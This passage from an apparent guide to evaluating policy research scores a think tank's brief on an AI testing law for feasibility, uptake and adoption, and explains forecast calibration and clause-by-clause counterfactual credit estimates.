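| Technical grounding | Two outside laboratories can follow the duty and produce comparable reports | Both can count hours, but only one includes time spent setting up automated tests | 2 |
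| Political feasibility | A dated forecast gives adoption a better than even chance and names who must agree at each step | In October 2027 the team put the chance at 30 percent by the end of 2028. It had a sponsor but had spoken to nobody who would enforce the law | 1 |
| Uptake | A government document uses the research, and an official independently confirms it | The committee's analysis names the brief, and a staff member says without prompting that the clause came from it. Overton has no record of this | 3 |
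| Adoption | The whole proposal is binding | The law requires scores and hours but not audits | 2 |

The feasibility score stays at 1 even though the bill passed, because raising it afterwards would make it a second measure of adoption. A 30 percent forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened. But if a think tank gives 20 proposals a 30 percent chance each and 15 become law, its forecasts are much too low.

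It is better not to add up the scores. This proposal would get 11 out of 15, but a proposal that scored 0 for technical grounding and full marks for everything else would get 12, even though nobody could carry it out.

The scorer still has to estimate the team's contribution, and should do so clause by clause. Suppose another state already required companies to publish test scores, and the sponsor had praised that law. Three people who know the legislature separately estimate the chance that the new law would have included this requirement without the team. Their estimates are 80, 90 and 95 percent, so the median leaves a 10 percent chance that the team made the difference. For the clause on testers' hours, their estimates are 10, 20 and 50 percent, which leaves an 80 percent chance. The report to the funder should include the wide spread on the second clause as well as the median.

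The team can claim credit for the clause on testers' hours, but most of the law would have passed without the team's work.

The sheet has no row for real-world effects because, in this example, companies file their first reports in 2029. The scorer should then check whether the reports include the hours testers spent, and whether the regulator has ever questioned a good score because those hours were too few.
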